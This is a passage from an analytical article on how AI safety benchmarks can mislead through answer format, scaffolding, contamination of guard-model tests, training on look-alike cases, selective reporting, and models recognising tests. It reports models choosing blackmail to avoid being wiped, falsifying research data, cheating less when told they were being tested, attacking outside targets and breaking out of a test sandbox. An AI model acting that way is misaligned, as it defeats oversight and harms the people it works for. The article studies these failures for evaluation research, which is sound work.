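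Multiple-choice scoring, which is supposedly mechanical, has also caused problems. In February, the multiple-choice and open-ended scores on BBQ differed by 16.2 points. Since then, the multiple-choice score has risen from 83.0% to 94.3%, while the open-ended score has not changed.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also gives some support to the idea that format can change how models rank. It tested three small models on BBQ's gender items, and Mistral 7B was the most biased in multiple choice but the least biased in open-ended answers. This comparison has a similar weakness, because a person or program has to sort the free-text answers into categories, and overcautious sorting may account for part of the drop in measured bias.

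The researcher wants developers to publish both scores, but found no major model report that even named the question format. Naming the format takes no effort, but adding an open-ended version requires an extra run and a judge model, which introduces its own errors.

### Opposite effects on sycophancy

Map-reduce changed individual models' sycophancy scores, but the average across the five models with valid data barely moved. The share of answers that resisted the user's view went from 33.8% to 34.2%, which made map-reduce appear harmless.

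| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

With about 500 items per model, the three middle changes could be due to chance, but the changes for Opus and Llama 4 are far too large for that. A company that chose map-reduce based on the average would have made Opus much more sycophantic.

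One possible cause is that the sub-questions sometimes reveal the user's politics or values. Opus's sub-questions did so on about half the items, and it resisted the user on only 18.7% of those, compared with 46.0% of the rest. Llama 4's revealed such details on a quarter of items, with a similar gap, so it may have improved because most of its workers had no user views to agree with. However, the researcher looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the items where sub-questions reveal the user's views may be the more political ones. DeepSeek also doesn't fit this explanation well, because its sub-questions revealed these details most often, on 58% of items, but it lost only 4.2 points.

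### Whether an average score can rank models

If models change places from test to test, an average over several tests may say little about which model is safer in general. The generalizability coefficient measures this. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the method, gives the formula, which for AI models reads

*G* = *σ*²(models) / ( *σ*²(models) + *σ*²(reordering) )

The first variance describes how much models differ in their average scores over all the tests and scaffolds that one would accept as equally good. The second describes how much a particular choice of tests and scaffolds changes the models' order. A *G* of 1 means that any other acceptable choice would produce the same ranking, and a *G* of 0 means that the ranking reflects only the choice made. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies the same coefficient to the ranking of models by their average over six benchmarks.

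In the scaffolding study, *G* is 0.251. The variance between models is about 0.00069, which means a model typically differs from the overall average by 2.6 percentage points. The formula for *G* implies that the variation that changes how models rank is about 4.5 points, which is larger than the differences between models. Most of this variation comes from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another, so adding benchmarks would help, but slowly. With 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, the projected *G* is still only 0.51.

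The 95% interval for *G* runs from 0.000 to 0.879, or from a useless ranking to a very good one. It is this wide because the calculation uses only five models, Gemini having been left out for lack of sycophancy data. Other reasonable choices also change the estimate considerably, raising it to 0.58 without the sycophancy test and to 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini. So nobody has shown whether an average of these four tests ranks models reliably. The February account, which estimated *G* at exactly zero from data that still included the wrong Gemini answers, called separate reporting "a mathematical necessity". Separate reporting is still sensible while the question is open, and the same doubt applies to any public ranking that averages safety tests.

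Repeating a test under the same conditions shows only that its score is stable under those conditions. *G* applies only to rankings. For a pass mark such as the burglary benchmark's 5%, the tutorial recommends a stricter coefficient that also accounts for how much the choice of conditions raises or lowers all scores together.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Anyone who can choose the format, scaffold, scorer and set of models can try many combinations and publish the one whose result they like best. Psychology had a similar problem. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes a large project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before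 they collect data.

Some economists think this is pointless when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that it is more necessary in such cases, since nothing else discourages a researcher from trying another prompt. Vaccaro worries less about ordinary benchmarks, arguing that fixed items and standard metrics leave researchers little discretion, but the 19.6 points on sycophancy suggest that they still have plenty.

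The scaffolding study had a registered plan with four specific predictions about individual benchmarks, one of which came true. The critic reduced sycophancy, as predicted, by 2.1 points. Another prediction was that scaffolds wouldn't affect TruthfulQA, but map-reduce lowered the score by 19.3 points. The plan also called for a judge model to mark refusals. An early version of the study used a keyword search instead, which would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of its five exploratory findings. Readers can see all this because the study lists its departures from the plan, including a different statistical model and a sixth AI model added later. The format comparison, arguably the most useful part of the study, was exploratory and deserves less confidence than the registered tests.

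The value of a registered plan depends on how detailed it is and when it was registered. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses a strict plan. A single file holds the predictions, pass criteria, prompts and marking scripts, and software recomputes the file's digital fingerprint at every change to the code, so nobody can reword a criterion unnoticed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting checklist, covers whether a public plan existed before the test did.

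Researchers could still run the whole experiment in private and register it afterwards. Vaccaro would have them disclose their trial runs, which relies on their honesty. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering a plan and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried 11 set-ups on 20 models in two tasks with no real effect. A set-up that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases in one task and 72.7% in the other.

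Those figures make the proposal look slightly better than it is. In the second task, a "false effect" meant a result of at least 53% on 100 items when the true rate was 50%. A fair coin flipped 100 times gives 53 or more heads about 31% of the time, so roughly 69% of false effects would disappear on any independent repeat, with or without a new model. The proposal also suits outside evaluators better than developers, who can run their own models long before release. Registration limits flexible analysis but does nothing to prevent gaming, since the plan is public.

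### Running every reasonable analysis

To make a specification curve, a researcher runs every defensible version of an analysis, instead of fixing a single plan, and plots the results from lowest to highest. Vaccaro did this for anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher who chose settings selectively could have published either result.

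The main curve in the scaffolding study is much smaller. It has 18 analyses, which combine three choices of benchmarks, three choices of models and two ways to treat unreadable answers. Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18, by 27% to 49%. It also lowered them in 249 of a wider set of 256 analyses. The direction of the effect is therefore solid for these tests, though the registered plan called for 1,000 to 2,000 analyses.

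A curve covers only the choices its maker thought of. Thomas and colleagues therefore consider it an inadequate safeguard, since a researcher can choose flattering checks as easily as flattering results. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) uses AI agents with opposing outlooks to analyse the same data, in an attempt to cover more choices. The agents produced 4,392 analyses of one question about immigration and welfare, though each side favoured certain choices.

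The scaffolding study's sole author built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test, so it is useful that some of the analyses leave Opus out. Without Opus, the pooled loss under map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 points to 5.6, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. The main result therefore still holds without Opus's scores, but these analyses can't show whether Opus wrote prompts or marking code that happen to suit its own style. Testing that would require repeating the study with software built another way.

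Mistakes in such code can change scores substantially. In a side experiment, the program that extracted answers looked for a single capital letter, so when a model began its reply with "I can determine that", the program recorded the answer as option I. With this error, the scores of two commercial scaffolds differed by 48 points. Correcting it reduced the gap to 15. The researcher found the error by reading the models' replies next to their scores; a specification curve did not reveal it.

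## Safety filters tested on published and unpublished prompts

Contamination can make a score misleading even when the scorer and format are sound. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tests for it by comparing the scores of ten guard models on published and newly written prompts. Guard models are filters that read requests to a chatbot and block those they classify as harmful. All ten are free to download, and most come from large companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba.

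### A 57-point gap

Young gave each filter 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from published collections, including JailbreakBench, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. A filter is right when it blocks a harmful prompt or lets a harmless one through. Young reports separate scores for nine filters.

| Filter | Published prompts | New prompts | Gap in points | Gap on harmful prompts only |
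|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
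| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B has the best score on the published prompts, but it gets only 33.8% of the new ones right. There are 145 new prompts, so the standard error of that score is √(0.338 × 0.662 / 145) ≈ 0.039, and the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 42%. The published prompts add little uncertainty because there are so many of them, and the 95% interval for the gap between the two scores runs from about 49 to 65 points.

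More than half of the new prompts belong to two categories, so the prompts are probably not independent. But the gap would still be far from zero even if the true standard error were three times as large, as in Miller's reading test. For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, however, the gap is 6.5 points and the margin of error is almost nine, so the true gap may be zero.

### What else differed between the old and new prompts

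The published set contains 500 harmless prompts out of 1,300, while the new set contains only 10 out of 145. A filter that let everything through would therefore score 38.5% on the published prompts and 6.9% on the new ones, a gap of nearly 32 points, even if it had never trained on anything. LlamaGuard-3-8B is fairly close to such a filter, since it blocks only 21.8% of harmful prompts overall.

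The last column of the table uses Young's totals to make a fairer comparison, on harmful prompts alone. The totals don't show how many of the ten harmless new prompts each filter let through, so each gap is given as a range that covers every possibility from none to all ten. Five filters still have a clear gap. For the other four, the gap is small enough to be mostly or entirely chance, and LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap shrinks from 26 points to at most three.

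The new prompts are also harder, because Young deliberately made their harmful purpose less obvious. This could explain much of the drop on the new prompts, since results also varied widely among the published sets. Across all ten filters, the error rate was between 8.9% and 27.8% on JailbreakBench's categories but above 54% on the two other published sets of harmful prompts. Unless developers happened to train on JailbreakBench and not the others, most of that difference must come from the prompts themselves.

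Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination, and that someone who writes the prompts for their own test may favour attacks they expect to succeed. Young also withheld the new prompts to prevent misuse. This is reasonable, but outsiders can't check how subtle the prompts are or whether a filter was wrong to let them through.

In another experiment, Young tried seven versions of the instructions around the prompts, and Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point. Young takes this as a sign that the filter understands harm. But 90% of the prompts were the published ones, and a filter that had memorised them would have been just as stable, so the result doesn't count against contamination.

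Young recommends judging filters mainly by how well they generalise, and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best on that measure. This is a surprising choice, because the filter gave the right verdict on only 49.9% of harmful prompts. It let 12.5% through, and in the remaining cases, more than a third, it apparently returned nothing that Young's program could read as a verdict. Sometimes it answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. A bad filter can also do well on this measure, since one that blocks nothing has no gap between its scores on published and new harmful prompts. A buyer would do better to compare filters' scores on new prompts, together with the share of harmless prompts that each one blocks.

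### A design that could isolate contamination

A test can measure contamination only if its new prompts match the old ones in topic, length, difficulty and share of harmless items. The surest way to match them is to hold some items back from the start, as Bean and colleagues recommend, and to choose those items at random. The test would also have to be much larger than Young's, because measuring a gap to within five points can take about 770 public prompts and as many hidden ones.

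When the old prompts are already public, matching is never perfect, so the design also needs a comparison model that can't have seen them, for example one trained before they appeared. The estimate is then

contamination effect ≈ (old − new, suspect model) − (old − new, comparison model)

Suppose a suspect filter scores 20 points lower on the new prompts and an older filter scores 15 points lower. The new prompts are probably about 15 points harder, which leaves about five points that contamination could explain. Young's study has no such comparison. The two filters must also be similar enough that the same prompts are difficult for both, which is hard to guarantee when filters differ as much as these nine.

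Researchers who control the training can measure the effect of contamination by training the same model with and without the benchmark data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one such experiment with a small Qwen model. One version trained on 15,000 clean examples. The other trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks, and its average score on them was 10.8 points higher. It gained 18 points on one maths contest and none on another. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, beat the contaminated one by eight points on average, so a high score alone is not a reason to suspect contamination.

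*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of security research, leaked between 20% and 100% of the test items into a code model's training data, and the model's score rose almost in proportion. Nobody outside Alibaba can run an experiment like this on Qwen3Guard's original training, so outsiders have to rely on indirect methods.

### How the detection methods fail

The simplest method is to search the training data for the test items. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) did this for a guard model for AI agents and found no runs of ten or more words shared between the training data and two safety tests. This is good evidence against verbatim copies, but the search would miss paraphrases. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4.

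A more flexible search compares meanings instead of words. *StepGuard* (2026) used a language model to rate how similar each test instruction was to its closest match in the training data, on a scale with a maximum of 1. At least 99.7% of the instructions scored below 0.90. But nobody knows how much similarity it takes to raise a test score, so the researchers also removed training examples whose tools closely resembled those in the tests and retrained the filter. Its results did not get systematically worse. Retraining is a much better check than measuring similarity, but it requires access to the training data. For closed models, Angulo and colleagues think the honest entry under contamination is often "unknown", which their proposed reporting form accepts.

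Outsiders can ask a model to complete a test item from its opening words. A model that succeeds has very probably seen the item, but failure proves little, because in *Chasing Shadows* a model failed to reproduce any of the texts the researchers had just trained it on.

Some benchmark authors make this kind of check easier by adding a marker, a long random string that appears nowhere else, to their files. Developers can search for the marker and leave those files out of training. If a model can complete the string, it has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. A model that can't complete it may still have trained on the prompts, because somebody who reposts a few of them on a forum is unlikely to copy the marker, and a careless or dishonest developer can delete the marker and keep the prompts.

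The remaining method is to write new items and keep them private. According to Angulo and colleagues, this blocks only one of five ways a model can get information about the answers. A private item may draw on a published source that was in the model's training data. It may call for a prediction about something that happened before the model's training ended. It may follow a familiar pattern, so that a filter recognises the type of prompt without identifying why it is harmful. And a model with internet access may find the answers during the test. Cutting off that access usually helps, but in July 2026 models taking a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment.

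Developers seldom report on all five routes. In a study by Angulo and colleagues, two coders reviewed 41 documents and found none that addressed all five. About half of the documents were evaluation papers, and AI organisations had released the rest. The coders often disagreed about which routes applied to a document, so the more detailed counts are less reliable.

Fresh items also become less useful over time. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that an item helps to compare the best models only while its difficulty is close to the limit of their abilities. As models improve, fewer people can write such items and the price goes up. The steep price rise is an assumption of their model, though, and their labour data come from micro1, a vendor with an interest in the conclusion. Esposito and Zhang also favour private items with published procedures.

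### Rewording as a test of memory

Outsiders can also reword the questions. A new wording should lower a model's score if it has memorised the original question, but not if it has the ability being tested. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a variant of this idea to audit 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark.

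In the clean condition, one copy of a model reads the question and passes on everything in it, and another copy answers from that message alone. In the noisy condition, between one and nine copies read the question, and each has instructions to delete some useful details, rewrite the rest and add irrelevant material. The answering copy sees only their combined output. The audit then calculates

gain = accuracy with noise − accuracy without noise

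Damaged questions should be harder, so a model should beat its clean score on them only by chance. Song and colleagues take repeated gains over the clean score as a sign that the fragments triggered recall of the test. They found gains in 62 of the 108 combinations of model and noise setting (the number of noisy copies). DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen3-Next-80B both scored 52% in the clean condition, but DeepSeek-Chat beat that score at one noise setting and Qwen3-Next-80B at all nine, so by this interpretation DeepSeek-Chat's clean score is more trustworthy.

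The evidence for that is weak. A single extra correct answer counts as a positive gain. At Qwen3-Next-80B's best setting, 12 answers went from wrong to right and five went from right to wrong, and 17 coin tosses give 12 or more heads about 7% of the time. All nine settings are also compared with the same clean run, so if the model scored low in that run by chance, all nine comparisons will look suspicious.

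Some gains are much larger but hard to interpret. Qwen3.5-35B rose from 16% in the clean condition to 42% with nine noisy copies. If the questions have four options, as is common, 16% is below the 25% expected from guessing. The same model scored zero at three other settings, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B scored zero at five settings in a row, then 54% at the next. Contamination seems unlikely to cause this pattern. More likely, the models often failed to reply with a single letter, as the rules required, and some of the gains came from fewer formatting failures.

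Several damaged copies may also together contain the whole question, since each deletes different details. Several wordings of a question can help a model even if the question wasn't in its training data. In Faghih, Cheng and colleagues' *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), six of seven models gave more correct answers when they first wrote several paraphrases of the question. To attribute gains to memory, the audit would need a comparison model whose training data can't have included the benchmark. Applying the audit to safety filters would raise a further problem, because deleting details from a harmful prompt can make it harmless, which changes the correct verdict.

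Faghih and colleagues' main experiment gives reason for caution about rewording tests in general, because it shows that a model that fails a reworded question has not necessarily memorised the original. They paraphrased questions from four benchmarks and gave them to 13 models. Human annotators agreed that 92–98% of the paraphrases they checked asked exactly the same thing as the original. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but individual answers were much less stable. For example, Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wording and by majority vote over all the wordings, but its answers to 23% of the questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

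But the changes don't always cancel out. On GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, all 13 models had lower average accuracy across the different wordings than on the original wording, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. The models may have memorised the original problems, or the paraphrases may be slightly harder to follow, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The best evidence on safety prompts comes from *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), which turned 200 HarmBench requests into templates in 60 languages and paraphrased each template twice. For six of the seven models in this comparison, the paraphrases produced slightly fewer unsafe answers overall than the main templates. The Swiss model Apertus-70B had the largest drop, from 15.0% to 11.8%. The result is less clear for individual requests, because paraphrases did worse more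 often than they did better for four models. On a second set of prompts, taken from WildGuardMix, paraphrasing increased unsafe answers for all seven models, by up to 3.7 points. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a HarmBench request is one direct sentence, while a WildGuardMix prompt is long and elaborate.

So rewording a harmful prompt doesn't reliably make models fail, which weakens the idea that they only recognise familiar sentences. But the main templates were already translated and altered versions of the HarmBench requests, so this comparison provides little evidence about whether models memorised the exact originals. Olmo-3.1-32B gave unsafe answers to none of the original English prompts but to 13.7% of the translated versions. This could mean that it had memorised its refusals, or only that its safety training works less well outside English. Llama-3.3-70B's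 rate of unsafe answers instead fell from 13.0% on the originals to 5.3% on the translated versions.

### Why developers train on known harmful prompts

Training a safety filter on known harmful prompts is good practice, because leaving them out exposes the filter to requests that anybody can copy from the internet. But after that training, the prompts can no longer be used to test how well the filter handles harmful requests it hasn't seen.

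Such training can make models safer on prompts it doesn't include. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several models on examples derived from 2,000 WildGuardMix prompts, with refusals for harmful requests and helpful answers for harmless ones. Unsafe answers on HarmBench fell from 15.9% to 1.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 21.5% to 4.3% for Olmo-3-7B, although the training data contained no version of a HarmBench request. Part of the improvement came from refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones. Olmo's refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose from 2.7% to 28.4%, and a second round of training reduced them only to 19.8%. If the researchers had also trained on HarmBench, its score would not have shown how much of the improvement carried over to new requests.

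Legitimate training is sometimes hard to distinguish from contamination. *HARC* (2026), which presents a method of safety training, reports that one of the training sets in its comparisons overlaps with its attack tests in topic but not in exact prompts. Angulo and colleagues sensibly count earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets a model reach the score without the ability that the score is supposed to show. By this rule, Qwen3Guard's 91.0% is fair evidence that it blocks many well-known harmful prompts, whether or not it trained on them, but poor evidence about unpublished prompts.

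Developers of coding tests can retire a spoiled benchmark more easily. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop using a test of 500 real programming tasks. Most major developers had used the test, and OpenAI had also used it to help track dangerous abilities under its own safety policy. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI blamed contamination, but also found that at least 59.4% of the tasks it audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit covered the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty. Contamination raises scores while faulty tests lower them, which made the 80.9% very hard to interpret. Epoch AI's results page for the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed".

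OpenAI could recommend a replacement benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but a safety filter still has to block old harmful prompts because people will keep sending them. Developers can keep using those prompts to check that known weaknesses stay fixed, as long as they measure performance on unfamiliar requests with a separate set, such as the hidden prompts behind the AILuminate grade. Neuwinger and colleagues show how to keep training and test prompts separate when most are variants of one another. They split the original WildGuardMix prompts into 2,000 for training and 500 for testing before making any variants, and every translation and paraphrase stayed in the same set as its source. Splitting the prompts at the start takes a developer almost no extra work, but outsiders can't confirm it was done without access to the training data.

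## Training that raises a test score without making a model safer

A developer can train a model for a test without using any of the test's prompts, by writing new training cases that resemble them. Anthropic tried this on its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then behaved better on the test but not in separate audits. A developer can also inflate its score by choosing which results to publish or by submitting a special version of the model. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently because of it.

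### Training on look-alike cases

The test consists of fictional dilemmas, called honeypots, that tempt the model to misbehave. In the best-known one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to have it wiped and is also having an affair. The model can blackmail the employee or let the wipe go ahead. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research. Two other honeypots give the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

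Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to write tens of thousands of similar scenarios. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the AI behaved well, then measured how often it misbehaved across the three honeypots. Sonnet 4's main training ended before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so accidental contamination can't explain the results.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
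|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in situations nearly identical to the test helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the AI also explained its reasons worked much better. The most efficient training data, the "difficult advice" set, looked least like the test. In it, a user can reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, and the AI only gives advice. Sonnet 4 did as well on the honeypots with this set as it had with 28 times as much data that resembled them.

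Training on look-alike dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, an audit that covers a wider range of bad behaviour. The model trained on difficult advice did best overall on that audit. Kutasov and colleagues call the look-alike approach risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

The audit is the study's most important evidence but also its least detailed. Its scores appear in a chart, with no numbers in the text, and come from an older version of an audit that Anthropic designed itself. The 1% honeypot result would not be convincing alone, because the advice data is less independent of the honeypots than it seems. The process that generated the data began with a description of the fault that concerned the researchers, an AI's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The researchers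 also tried many datasets and compared them by honeypot score, which mildly fits the training to the test.

Using training data unlike the test is not enough either. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly lower than with no extra training.

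Other indirect training also carried over to the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The starting rate is higher than 22% because this experiment used a different starting model and only the blackmail test. In a related experiment with smaller models, the benefit of such documents lasted through a later stage of training.

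Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when a model's safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one of their tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that some safety training works only in narrow circumstances, but it doesn't prove that this is why training on examples resembling the test failed.

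Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas that resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways.

### Choosing the results and the version

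Selective reporting is hard to document because developers usually leave no public record of the tests they ran but did not report. One case is visible because Anthropic had published results on the blackmail dilemmas for previous models, then withheld the full results for Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. According to the model report, quoted in Willison (2025), Haiku 4.5 had shown many clear signs of recognising the test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in a real emergency.

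In this case the company probably gave up a good score. It reported in 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on these dilemmas. Haiku 4.5's own score means little, because the model had trained on similar cases and often recognized that it was being tested.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how selective reporting could make a model look better. It includes results from HealthBench, which measures the quality and safety of medical answers. HealthBench has four versions, and OpenAI gives each score with and without a correction for length, since long answers tend to collect more points. Astra comes first in four of the eight resulting comparisons with four earlier models. On the standard version, it is first with the correction and third without it. OpenAI published all eight results and had used the correction in earlier reports, so there is no sign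 that it chose the method to suit Astra. But a developer could publish only the four favourable results, all of them accurate, and its model would appear to lead in every comparison.

In 2025 Meta entered Llama 4 on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The Decoder's *Most LLM benchmarks are flawed, casting doubt on AI progress metrics* recounts that Meta later admitted the entry was a chat version tuned for the ranking. People had therefore voted on a different version from the one developers could download.

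LMArena is not a safety test, but safety testers often face a milder form of the same problem because they need to start testing before a model is finished. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that specialises in deception by AI models, tested what OpenAI describes as a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. Readers have to trust that later changes to the model would not have altered the results.

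### Models that recognise a test

Even an honest developer that tests the right version can get a misleading score if the model notices the test. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Sonnet 4.5 already did so often. Model reports from autumn 2026 give rates for this behavior, but the rates measure different things.

| Model | Test | What counts as recognition | Share of runs |
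|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audit | Signals inside the model link recognition to a choice it makes | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum effort | The model's reasoning mentions that it is in a test | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's coding tasks | The model's reasoning shows awareness of a test | 9.6% |

The rates are rising at both companies. Mythos 5.2's rate was 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. Apollo found recognition in 41.1% of Astra's runs and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's, both at a slightly lower effort setting.

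In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified research data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, a rate about 200 times lower. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it. OpenAI similarly suggests treating a test much like a contaminated one when the model reasons about how somebody will grade or monitor it.

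A high rate of test recognition doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) mainly criticises the Mythos 5.2 report for giving almost no information about either. By Anthropic's definition, the 43% figure covers only cases where recognition shaped a substantive choice, but readers need to know whether the model would otherwise have chosen worse. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported more recognition than before but only modest effects on behaviour.

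A small outside experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a task it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the result is also relevant to the 43%. However, the experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

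Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the model attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced its actions.

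OpenAI tried to estimate how much test recognition affected its own results. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. Recognition stated in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but unstated recognition still might, and OpenAI found in the same report that Astra's written reasoning is less revealing than Sol's.

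### Scores that rise with general ability

A safety score can also go up when a developer has done no safety work. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues combined many models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of general ability, then checked how closely safety scores followed it. Many followed it closely, including scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, a misuse of scores they called "safetywashing" in their paper of the same name.

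A model that repeats fewer misconceptions because it knows more is still more truthful, which benefits its users. But its higher score is weak evidence about the developer's safety research, and gives no reason to expect improvement in qualities that don't come with knowledge.

Later work supports part of this picture. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy follows reasoning ability more closely than it follows other bias tests, a clear case of the same problem. Refusal behaves differently. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, found almost no correlation (0.01) between how strictly models refuse requests and how truthful they are. The study did not compare safety scores with general ability, so it can't show whether the 2024 pattern still holds for newer models.

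### Item response theory

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a method from educational testing. Item response theory treats each answer as the result of a model's underlying ability and the properties of the test item. In the version they chose, the probability that a model passes an item is

*P* = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −*a* ( *θ* − *b* ) ) )

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, which describes how sharply the item separates models near that difficulty. "Ability" here means only a tendency to give the answers that the benchmark rewards, such as refusals.

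Suppose item 212 of the burglary benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. Models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 would pass it 12%, 50% and 88% of the time, respectively. If the discrimination were only 0.5, they would pass it 38%, 50% and 62% of the time, and the result would be much less useful for telling the models apart.

The researchers estimated these values from 192 models' answers to 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. A computer can then pick the most informative items for each model. About ten such items were enough to estimate the full score on several benchmarks, at 1–3% of the usual cost.

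The researchers compared the estimated abilities of the 134 models with complete data to find out what the benchmarks have in common. A single "safety" factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How they were scored |
|---|---|---|
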